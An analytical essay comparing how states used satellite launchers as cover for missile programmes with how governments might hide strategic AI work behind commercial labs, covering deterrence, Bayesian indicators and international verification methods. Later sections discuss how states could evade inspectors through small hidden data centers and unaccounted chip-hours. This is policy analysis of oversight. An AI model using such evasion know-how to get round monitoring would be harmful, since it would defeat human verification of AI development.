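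The weight a launcher can put into orbit may be very small. India's first launcher, the SLV-3, could orbit only about 35 kilograms, whereas a new nuclear power's warhead is likely to weigh several hundred. But the SLV-3's first stage, used in a missile, could carry a one-tonne payload about 1,500 kilometres, because the shorter flight needs a speed of only 3.6 kilometres per second.

Michael Elleman, who spent 20 years developing ballistic missiles at Lockheed Martin, described the differences in two articles, *Prelude to an ICBM?* (2013), on North Korea, and *Iran's Satellite Launch* (2019). The table combines his main points with the results of the calculation above.

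| | Satellite launcher | Long-range missile |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Stays in space | Must survive the heat and stress of re-entry |
| Path | Levels off at the height of the orbit, often a few hundred kilometres | Rises to about 1,300 kilometres on an efficient 10,000-kilometre flight |
| Upper stages | Low thrust, long burn | High thrust |
| Propellant | Can be a liquid that crews load just before launch | Preferably solid, or a liquid that can stay in the tanks |
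| Preparation | Days or weeks, with pauses for bad weather | Must fire at short notice in any conditions |
| Basing | A fixed pad that everyone knows about | A mobile vehicle or a hardened silo |
| Testing | Flights that try to reach orbit | Repeated flights that return a payload to Earth |

A rocket can work as a missile without having every feature in the right-hand column. The Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, weighed more than 270 tonnes and needed a large fixed pad. The Soviet Union never deployed more than six, but derivatives of the R-7 have flown more than 1,800 space missions.

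### India turned a launcher into a missile

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), a civilian agency, launched the SLV-3 four times between August 1979 and April 1983. The first attempt failed, and the second put a satellite into orbit in July 1980. Abdul Kalam, who led the project, then moved to the defence ministry's research organisation to direct India's missile programme. Only about a dozen scientists also moved, according to *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program* (Mistry, 2001). Kalam designed the Agni missile by putting a liquid-fuelled second stage, derived from a short-range missile, on top of the SLV-3's solid-fuelled first stage.

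India first tested its Agni missile on 22 May 1989. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *India's Missiles* (1989) calls it the first strategic missile derived from a civilian space programme. Foreign governments had helped that programme without intending to help India build a missile. NASA sent India reports on its Scout rocket, which India's SLV-3 space launcher closely resembles. West Germany's aerospace agency tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in a wind tunnel and trained Indian engineers in guidance and heat-resistant materials. After the Agni test, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called the missile "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system".

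It isn't clear that the SLV-3 was a cover from the beginning. The Bulletin's article treats it as one, arguing that its satellites did little more than report on the rocket's performance and that no country pays for long-range rockets just to explore space. Mistry found that ISRO's early leaders opposed military uses of their work. But in July 1974, two months after India's nuclear explosion and five years before the SLV-3's first flight, the agency's head told a parliamentary committee that India could produce medium-range missiles with its own solid fuels and guidance. This looks more like a government keeping an option open than one carrying out a secret plan, and an outsider in 1980 would have had trouble telling the two apart.

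The conversion was slow, partly for political reasons. India suspended the Agni programme in 1996 and revived it after its nuclear tests of 1998. The single-stage Agni-I, which uses a modified SLV-3 booster, entered service in 2007, according to CSIS's profile *Agni-I*.

India's larger launchers did not become missiles, despite predictions that they would. Speier's 2006 article *U.S. Space Aid to India* warned of reports that India was planning an ICBM with motors from its Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle. Such a missile could have weighed 275 tonnes, more than any ICBM then in service. Mistry had already explained that the rocket would make a poor missile because it was too heavy for its payload and the boosters strapped to its sides would make it hard to move by road or rail. India instead developed larger versions of the Agni and in April 2012 tested one with a range of 5,000 kilometres.

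### North Korea built its missiles separately

On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. American intelligence agencies had expected a two-stage missile, but the rocket had a third stage and carried a small satellite. Weeks earlier, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had warned that North Korea could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. In 1999 a National Intelligence Estimate predicted that North Korea would test an ICBM, the Taepodong-2, by the end of that year. North Korea instead agreed to stop long-range tests and did so until 2006.

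North Korea's large rockets had a poor record, according to the dates compiled in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Elleman and the National Committee on North Korea).

| Date | Rocket | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Taepodong-1 | Third stage failed |
| July 2006 | Taepodong-2 | Exploded after about 42 seconds |
| April 2009 | Unha-2 | Third stage failed |
| April 2012 | Unha-3 | Failed during the first stage |
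| December 2012 | Unha-3 | Satellite reached orbit but sent no signals |
| February 2016 | Kwangmyongsong | Satellite reached orbit |

The 2006 rocket failed too early for anyone to tell where it was going. Elleman found that the other flights up to 2012 followed paths suited to satellite launches. The Unha-3 would also have made a poor weapon. It weighed more than 90 tonnes, too much for a practical mobile launcher, and any silo in North Korea would be within 200 kilometres of the coast and exposed to attack. Elleman estimated that its first two stages could carry a warhead 5,000 to 6,000 kilometres, not far enough to reach the continental United States.

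Two days after its satellite launch failed in April 2012, North Korea paraded six new mobile missiles through Pyongyang. Thielmann (2012), in *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Development*, reported that experts considered them mock-ups and concluded that any North Korean ICBM threat to the American mainland would probably be delayed into the 2020s. 38 North's *The Unveiling of North Korea’s ICBM* (2012) had argued before the launch that the dispute over the satellite was distracting from a more important development, the gradual unveiling of an actual ICBM force. Elleman also expected any ICBM to be a new design. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, a road-mobile missile that used more energetic propellants than the Unha.

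North Korea's satellite programme seems to have distracted foreign governments from its missile programme more than it hid the missiles. But North Korea did use satellites as a cover in early 2022, when it described two launches as tests of equipment for a reconnaissance satellite. American officials concluded that it was testing parts of a new ICBM. On 24 March it flew an ICBM more than 6,200 kilometres high, and the missile came down only 1,080 kilometres away, according to Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test*. A steep path like this lets a state test a long-range missile without sending it across an ocean, but is useless for putting a satellite into orbit.

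### Iran has a civilian programme and a military one

Iran at first did the reverse of India, building its first launcher, the Safir, from a missile, the Shahab-3, which had a range of about 2,000 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Overdue ICBM* (2015). The Safir put a satellite into orbit in February 2009. The larger Simorgh first flew in 2016 and failed several times before reaching orbit in January 2024. After it failed in January 2019, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described the rocket as the first stage of an intercontinental missile. Elleman disagreed, because the Simorgh's upper stages had low-thrust engines that suit a satellite launcher and its first stage alone weighed about 75 tonnes.

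Elleman made an exception for large solid-fuel boosters, though, saying other governments would be right to protest if Iran began using them on its launchers. In April 2020 the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from Iran's civilian space agency, launched its own satellite on the Qased, a rocket with a liquid first stage and solid upper stages. *Iran's Ambitious Route to Space*, from the Saudi research institute Rasanah, says the Guard launched it from a mobile vehicle at the Shahroud missile test site. Outsiders had suspected the Guard had a space programme, but it had never acknowledged one. Rasanah argues that activity at the civilian spaceport had provided cover for Shahroud. In January 2024 the Guard put a satellite into orbit with the Qaem-100, which uses solid fuel in every stage.

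These launchers have more in common with missiles than the Simorgh does, but they don't show that Iran can bring a warhead back through the atmosphere or that satellites are merely an excuse. Jim Lamson and John Krzyzaniak argue in *Iran in Geo* (in Lewis) that Iran has ambitious goals in space that go well beyond developing rockets.

American intelligence agencies describe the missiles Iran could build without claiming that it has decided to build them. A Defense Intelligence Agency chart published in May 2025 showed that Iran had no ICBMs and projected 60 by 2035, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the chart said that Iran could use its space launchers to develop an ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". It also estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and projected up to 50.

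On 24 February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Two days later Reuters (2026) reported that the 2035 estimate had not changed and that U.S. intelligence reports did not support his claim. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the 2035 date and the condition in its annual threat assessment, but now said Iran had developed its launchers before the war.

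### How much does a launcher help?

American officials have said for years that satellite launches bring Iran closer to an ICBM. A 2017 intelligence report, quoted by CSIS, concluded that they "could shorten a pathway to an ICBM". In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, said they would "likely shorten the timeline", according to Army Recognition. Neither statement gives a figure for the time saved. Elleman agreed that launches provide useful experience but argued that they would not save much time or money, because a state would still have to develop a re-entry vehicle and test the rocket as a missile. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told The Express Tribune (2026) that Iran's space programme allowed it to launch a very long-range missile, but that Iran was far from having a re-entry vehicle that could protect a nuclear warhead.

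The historical record mostly supports Elleman. The Soviet Union was still testing the R-7 as a missile when it used one to launch Sputnik in 1957. The United States launched early satellites with modified Redstone, Thor and Atlas missiles, and Vanguard, which it designed for satellites, never became a weapon. China is a less clear case. It tested its DF-5 missile for the second time in 1973 and the third time in 1979. Between those tests, it launched satellites four times with a rocket that used DF-5 boosters, and Elleman thinks these flights probably helped solve some of the missile's problems.

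Elleman's 2013 article called the conversion of missiles into launchers the "universal trend". India, which the article did not discuss, is a clear exception because it used a solid-fuelled launcher stage in a missile. Hurd (2019), in *Do Iran's New Space Launchers Violate International Law?*, makes the narrower claim that no country had turned a liquid-fuelled launcher into a long-range missile. That claim does not cover solid-fuelled stages, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard now uses.

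The pattern of converting missiles into satellite launchers also has a simple explanation that may not apply to Iran. The United States, the Soviet Union and China wanted missiles urgently, so they already had some to convert when they became interested in satellites. They had little reason to disguise their missile programmes. A state that expects sanctions or an attack if it tests an ICBM has a reason to develop as much of the technology as possible through satellite launchers.

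Elleman's estimate of the remaining work may also be too high for a state that will accept an unreliable weapon. The 2013 article said a launcher would need at least half a dozen flights as a missile before it was ready for combat, and the 2019 article said a dozen. But Thielmann notes that India declared one version of the Agni operational after four successful development flights, and North Korea deployed its medium-range Nodong after only one. A government that mainly wants to frighten a rival might take the same risk with an ICBM.

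Even so, a rival would probably see some missile tests before the weapon was ready. It would get much less warning with AI, because a government could adapt and test a commercial model inside an ordinary data center.

### What the Security Council banned

The United Nations Security Council wrote different rules for North Korea and Iran. In 2006 it demanded that North Korea stop launching ballistic missiles, which left room to argue that a satellite launcher was something else. Resolution 1874 ruled out that argument in June 2009, two months after the Unha-2 launch, by demanding that North Korea not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology", whatever its purpose. Crail and Kimball, in *DPRK Now 0-4 On Long-Range Missile Tests*, cited this wording when they called the April 2012 satellite launch a clear violation.

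The United States had been less careful in its own deal with North Korea that February, which offered food aid in return for a halt to nuclear tests, uranium enrichment and "long-range missile launches". North Korea soon announced a satellite launch, and the two governments disagreed about whether the deal allowed it. The deal collapsed, and North Korea lost the promised 240,000 tons of food.

Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, the limits on Iran's missile activity depended on the missiles' purpose. The resolution "called upon" Iran not to undertake activity related to ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". It replaced Resolution 1929 of 2010, in which the UN Security Council decided that Iran "shall not" undertake activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Resolution 1929 also explicitly covered launches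 using ballistic missile technology. Hurd explains that lawyers usually read "decides" and "shall" as binding and "called upon" as a request. Adding "designed to be" also let Iran argue about its intentions.

A ban on capable missiles would have covered nearly every satellite launcher. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, uses a benchmark of 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres. The Simorgh could almost certainly meet it. Its first stage has four main engines of a type that North Korea uses singly in a missile that can reach Japan, and by the formula above, a 300-kilometre flight needs only about 1.7 kilometres per second. Hurd doubted that the Simorgh could meet the benchmark because it had not yet put a 90-kilogram satellite into orbit, but reaching orbit takes more than four times the speed of a 300-kilometre flight.

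Iran argued in a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2017) that the Simorgh was not a ballistic missile, let alone one designed for nuclear weapons. A later letter, circulated by the UN Security Council (2021), added that the resolution did not mention space launchers. The United States replied that the technology was "virtually identical to, and interchangeable with" that of nuclear-capable missiles, according to Crisis Group. Britain, France and Germany joined an American protest in 2017, while China's ambassador appeared to support Iran, according to DefenceTalk.

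The rule could be applied despite the words "designed to be". Elleman looked for signs of design in the missiles themselves. The Shahab-3's payload compartment and the weight it could carry pointed to a nuclear purpose, while some other Iranian missiles had nosecones too small for the nuclear device Iran had once planned. By this test, Iran was violating the resolution with some of its missiles but not with the Simorgh. That conclusion depended on documents Israel had captured from Iran's nuclear archive, which made it possible to compare the nosecones with the device.

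The restriction in Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2023. Three weeks earlier, the Guard had launched another Qased, which European governments and Israel reported to the Secretary-General, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2023). In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked "snapback", a procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring the earlier UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned a month later. On their reading, the binding ban in Resolution 1929 applies again. The Washington Institute had noted before the decision that this ban would have no expiry date. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid, so the parties now dispute whether the ban is in force as well as what it covers.

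North Korea has not obeyed the clearer rule imposed on it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts more than 272 North Korean missile launches between 2012 and 2025. The clearer wording did make it easier for the Security Council to agree on a response, at least for a while. The Council, including China, condemned the December 2012 satellite launch within six weeks. But Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after North Korea's ICBM test of March 2022, although nobody could plausibly have called that flight a satellite launch.

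Elleman objected to punishing satellite launches as severely as missile tests, because governments have limited sanctions and should save them for the tests that bring a weapon closest. The ban on North Korean launches did little economic harm, since North Korea had no satellite business to lose. A ban on frontier AI training regardless of purpose would avoid the same arguments about intent, but it would stop companies from developing products that millions of people use.

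## What could an observer look for that separates strategic from commercial AI work?

A rival that doesn't want to treat every AI company as a weapons programme needs evidence of what each company's work is for. Elleman could look for such evidence in Iran's hardware, such as the low-thrust upper stages that made the Simorgh a poor missile. AI models offer few such clues, so an analyst would have to study how a company behaves, including how it uses its chips, what it sells, whom it hires and how it guards its work.

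An indicator is a visible feature that is more common in strategic projects than in commercial ones. The best indicators are rare among ordinary companies, and a government seeking commercial cover would have to give up something valuable to avoid showing them. The table rates eight candidates on both criteria. The entries on computing and spending are supported by company accounts, and the other entries are rough judgements based on a few examples.

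| Indicator | Innocent explanation | How common among ordinary labs in 2026 | Cost to a deceiver of not showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little computation serves customers | Research and training are expensive, or the product is new | Very common | High: customers would take up scarce chips |
| The best model stays inside the company | Safety testing, or the model costs too much to sell | Common, at least for some weeks | High: releasing the model gives rivals access to it |
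| Spending far above revenue | Investors expect growth | Common | Low while investors are willing to pay |
| Staff clearances and secrecy | Government customers and trade secrets | Probably common at labs with defense contracts | Low: few people need to know the purpose |
| A fall in publication | Competition, or fear of misuse | Probably common | Moderate: publishing gives away some methods |
| Military or weapons data | Open defense sales, or safety tests | Probably common in small amounts | Low: useful data sets can be small |
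| State direction of research | Regulation, subsidies or export controls | Common in China, growing in the United States | Moderate: informal influence gives less control |
| Hardening against attack | Protection from theft and sabotage | Common against thieves, probably rare against missiles | High, unless the cover itself prevents an attack |

### Computing, money and secrecy

Commercial AI companies can spend most of their computing budgets on work other than serving customers. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of that year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $5.8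 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion, or 31%, on running models for users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and users in 2025.

It is therefore normal for an AI company to use two-thirds of its computing power for something other than serving customers. A share of 95% might be suspicious, but a young company with no product would also have a share that high. The share OpenAI used for customers changed by almost twenty percentage points in one year, so a sudden change at another company could also have an ordinary cause.

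Some Chinese developers publish similar figures. Epoch AI has used the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai released when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But a company that never sells shares to the public can keep its accounts private, and even audited accounts combine many kinds of research in one total.

Heavy losses are no more revealing, since commercial developers can run them too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, quotes figures that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Anthropic is in better shape, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). But its spending plans far exceed that income, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

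Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $567 billion would last about fourteen years. If spending keeps growing fourfold each year, it would last less than three. A foreign analyst who found such growth implausible might conclude that a government secretly planned to pay, though investors who expect the growth to continue would not need that explanation.

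Labs also use their best models internally. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, was doubling roughly every month. Rapid growth in internal use might be a sign that a lab is starting to automate AI research, the activity that MAIM's proposers most want to deter, but that research may also be part of the business plan the company has given its investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, as Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

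Secrecy and military data have innocent explanations too. The Pentagon contracts of 2025 gave several leading labs a reason to employ people with security clearances. OpenAI trained its open model on biology and hacking problems to learn how dangerous an attacker could make it. An inspector who found only the data might misjudge that project's purpose.

Hardening against a military attack looks like a more promising sign, because few businesses prepare for one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the MAIM proposal that Hendrycks helped write, notes that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. It also describes security at most labs as remarkably lax. A company that paid heavily to protect its chips from missiles would stand out. But a government whose project passes for an ordinary business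 may decide that nobody will attack it and not pay for protection.

### What a sighting is worth

The earlier estimate of what a defense contract reveals used Bayes' rule, which works most simply with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (rate among strategic projects / rate among commercial projects)

Suppose an analyst thinks 10% of frontier projects have a strategic purpose, so the odds are 1 to 9, and an indicator appears in 80% of strategic projects and 30% of commercial ones. These figures are invented for illustration. Seeing the indicator in a project multiplies the odds that it is strategic by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability from 10% to about 23%.

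Suppose 10 of 100 AI projects are strategic, and an indicator appears in 8 of them and in 27 of the 90 commercial projects. Of the 35 projects that show the indicator, 27 are commercial.

Three independent indicators with the same rates multiply the odds by 2.7 three times, which brings the probability to about 68%. Indicators are independent if, among projects of the same kind, seeing one doesn't make another more likely. Real indicators would rarely meet this condition. A company that catches a spy might restrict publication, vet its staff and strengthen its buildings in the same month, and an analyst would count three warnings that all had one cause.

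The table compares three cases. In the correlated case, a project that already shows one indicator shows each further one 90% of the time if it is strategic and 75% if it is commercial, so each further indicator multiplies the odds that the project is strategic by only 1.2. In the common case, the indicators are independent, but each appears in 95% of strategic projects and 90% of commercial ones.

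| Sightings | Independent | Correlated | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 23% | 23% | 10.5% |
| Two | 44% | 26% | 11% |
| Three | 68% | 30% | 12% |

If the three indicators always appeared together, the second and third would add no information and the probability would stay at 23%. Indicators that are common among ordinary labs are nearly useless even when they are independent. Several of the eight candidates probably belong in the right-hand column, because ordinary labs spend heavily, keep secrets and use their best models themselves.

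An analyst who raises the alarm only after seeing all three independent indicators will wrongly flag 2 or 3 of the 90 commercial projects, down from 27. But the analyst will also miss almost half of the 10 strategic projects.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the indicator appears in 50% of commercial projects instead of 30%, three independent sightings bring the probability to 31%, less than half the earlier figure. At the original rates, three sightings bring an analyst who starts at 1% to only 16%, and one who starts at 30% to 89%. Two governments with the same evidence about a company could therefore disagree about whether to sabotage it.

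Analysts can estimate how often commercial labs show an indicator by studying many of them. They have no comparable collection of confirmed strategic projects with commercial cover, so they have to base the 80% figure for those projects on theory or older technologies. A government hiding a project can also change that rate. Once it learns that foreign analysts watch for staff with security clearances, it can easily avoid that sign, and an analyst who still relies on it will start to miss projects.

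### Four problems with observation

The calculation assumes that analysts see an indicator whenever it is present. Jason Ross Arnold, who warned in an AI Frontiers commentary of false alarms and misses under MAIM, gives four reasons to doubt this.

Analysts may focus too much on chips, computing power and data centers, which are easy to count. Progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Arnold proposes that intelligence agencies track these too, along with talent and energy.

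A lab could also make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what had happened. A government that suspected this would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking on poor information. Each side would know the other faced the same choice, which would give both a reason to strike early.

The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. Spies would probably find Chinese labs harder to enter than Western ones, because China has fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. But Chinese companies release many open models, which anyone can study.

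Spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who learns how close a lab is to a breakthrough may also learn how to copy it, and the victim can't easily tell which the agent came for. Governments might respond with more secrecy, or spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

Arnold uses DeepSeek's R1 as an example of analysts watching the wrong things. DeepSeek credited its success partly to better algorithms, which a count of its chips would not have revealed. The release shocked financial markets and surprised American officials. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which took the officials' surprise as a sign that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research on the company. Officials sometimes overlook warnings, so this isn't certain, but if intelligence agencies did fail to predict a model from a known company with published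 research, the failure was serious.

All four problems mainly concern how far a rival has progressed. An agency that had predicted R1's quality and low cost would still have had to find out what, if anything, the Chinese government wanted from the model. Better observation of algorithms and talent would reduce misses caused by underestimating a lab, but would do much less to reduce those caused by mistaking a strategic project for a business.

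### Is poor visibility a problem only for MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but argue that this is true of any race to build superintelligence. They think states would spy on rival labs and prepare to sabotage them even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, talks about what each side will not tolerate, and eventually inspections. They also think speed is a smaller problem than critics suggest, because under most projections automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

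This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but a less convincing defence of acting on uncertain evidence. A government that overestimates a rival might otherwise waste money on a larger programme of its own, but if it has promised sabotage, the same mistake could lead to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that frightened governments will attack anyway, and that clear threats at least give rivals a chance to avoid provoking them. That may be true if everyone can recognise a provocation. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier companies are planning for automated research, so a threat against that activity would cover most of the industry.

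Their argument about hardening has a similar problem. They argue that a rival who protects its project after refusing to negotiate, and despite earlier steps of escalation, will have given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But by then the rival may have suffered sabotage, and an ordinary company would also protect itself after an attack. If 80% of strategic projects are hardened, but attacks have raised the share among commercial projects to 70%, seeing hardening raises an analyst's estimate that a project is strategic only from 10% to about 11%. The refusal to negotiate may be more informative, although governments also refuse inspections to protect trade secrets and unrelated military work.

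### What inspectors could establish

Observers could learn much more if governments agreed to let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can't reliably check compliance with rules on AI development from outside, because owners can use the same general-purpose hardware "with many different kinds of intent". States also find it much harder to prove that they lack a capability, or that no team is working on one, than to demonstrate a capability they have.

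Cooperation improves the prospects. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One method is to account for how chip time is used. Total chip time is limited, so the more of it inspectors can match to permitted work, the less remains for anything else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the network could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner declared. Sensors could measure power use to check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence gathering.

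Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself, and the layers have different weaknesses. A false declaration that got past the power meters might still fail a network check. Their results would therefore be closer to the independent case in the calculation above than a list of company habits would be. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They also expect inspectors to have trouble identifying a chip's work from its power use when the owner is trying to mislead them.

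Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller projects would require much more intrusive inspections. The late stages of training can use far less computing than that. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors accounted for 95% of those hours, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be more than twice what DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1. Baker and colleagues also recognise that a rule against using weapons data in large models could miss small models built for narrow military tasks.

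*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the most detailed list of methods, describing 28 mechanisms that could support a ban on certain AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring known organisations, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers secret data centers the hardest problem. The mechanisms for known organisations and chips matter more when strategic work is hidden behind a commercial purpose, because inspectors already know where the work is happening.

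Some of these mechanisms would examine the work itself. An AI system could read a lab's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden training method, without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. Other software could check power draw and memory use for signs of forbidden experiments. Such checks suit a rule about methods, since a particular training algorithm is either in the code or not, but under a rule against strategic purposes the software would have nothing definite to look for.

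Inspectors would learn more about the purpose of AI work by monitoring what people ask a model to do. A request to plan a naval blockade, for example, would be hard to explain as commercial use. Many AI companies already use software to screen requests for prohibited uses. But users can disguise their requests, and Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to cover almost all chips. Purpose is also hard to infer in automated AI research, where a request to improve a training algorithm looks the same whether the government or shareholders will benefit.

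Resident auditors could notice things that software misses, such as officials visiting the lab or a project that changes direction without a commercial reason. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would also offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. Scher cites as a model the American financial regulator's programme, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010.

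Whistleblowers and interviews are the most direct way to learn about purpose, because somebody has to know what it is. Baker and colleagues caution that these methods depend on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Under commercial cover, most engineers would not know of any secret plan, so even generous rewards could not get them to reveal one. Scher suggests that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that they are not doing forbidden research. This has the same weakness, because they could all sign honestly if the work is legal and only the government's plan for it is hidden.

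Research on AI verification has tended to leave out the purpose of the work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the detection of forbidden uses, including military research, to future work. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. A government's strategic project could pass all of these checks.

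The IAEA's job is to ensure that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods as a guide for AI. But diverting uranium leaves less of it at the civilian plant, whereas a government can copy a company's model without removing the original.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that a state could credibly show that its civilian computing power really serves civilian purposes. In a pilot project, Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code that all of them had inspected on data that each kept private. Similar methods could let inspectors check records of a model's use without reading them. Harack warns that existing chips probably wouldn't protect the data from a determined great power, and proposes a neutral data center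 that both sides would guard.

If the system worked and both governments had agreed what counts as military, inspectors could learn that a data center had run no military work during a given period. They would still have to decide how to classify AI research that could serve either purpose. The result would cover only the period they had checked, so a government that wanted to use the model differently could wait until the inspection was over.

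## Is it easier to hide intent than to hide a facility?

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about, so a government with a strategic purpose could hide its chips instead of disguising what they are for. Which is easier depends mostly on how many chips it needs.

### How small a data center can escape notice

Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The building can be small, about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to get rid of the heat. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. Smaller data centers use more ordinary equipment.

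| H100s | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study that used software to examine satellite images. The software found every data center above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power.

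Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% is not a detection rate. It has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. A secret data center is unlikely to hold more than that million, though this limit is loose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners try hard to hide them, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

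Frontier developers trained their models on roughly that many chips in 2025, so a government that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have run a real risk of discovery. It could have trained a less ambitious model with little risk. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could supply in about 12 weeks.

### Research needs fewer chips than training

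In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used one machine with eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

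These figures leave out failed experiments and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Google. They also describe past work, and the hardware used to develop new ideas has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 each year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still well below the size that satellites reliably find.

Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, but adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A secret laboratory could therefore invent a better training method with little risk of detection, but it would need a larger, more visible site to be confident that the method worked at scale. Automated AI research might need even more chips, because the AI systems doing the research would also run on them.

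The owner of a hidden site also needs advanced chips. Only a few companies can make them, so Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips from the factory to work better than searching for secret data centers. Tracking would not expose a hidden purpose behind commercial work, because a company that trains models in public can declare every chip it owns.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. It was supposedly a civilian biotechnology organisation, and many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export, but its main job was to develop and produce biological weapons.

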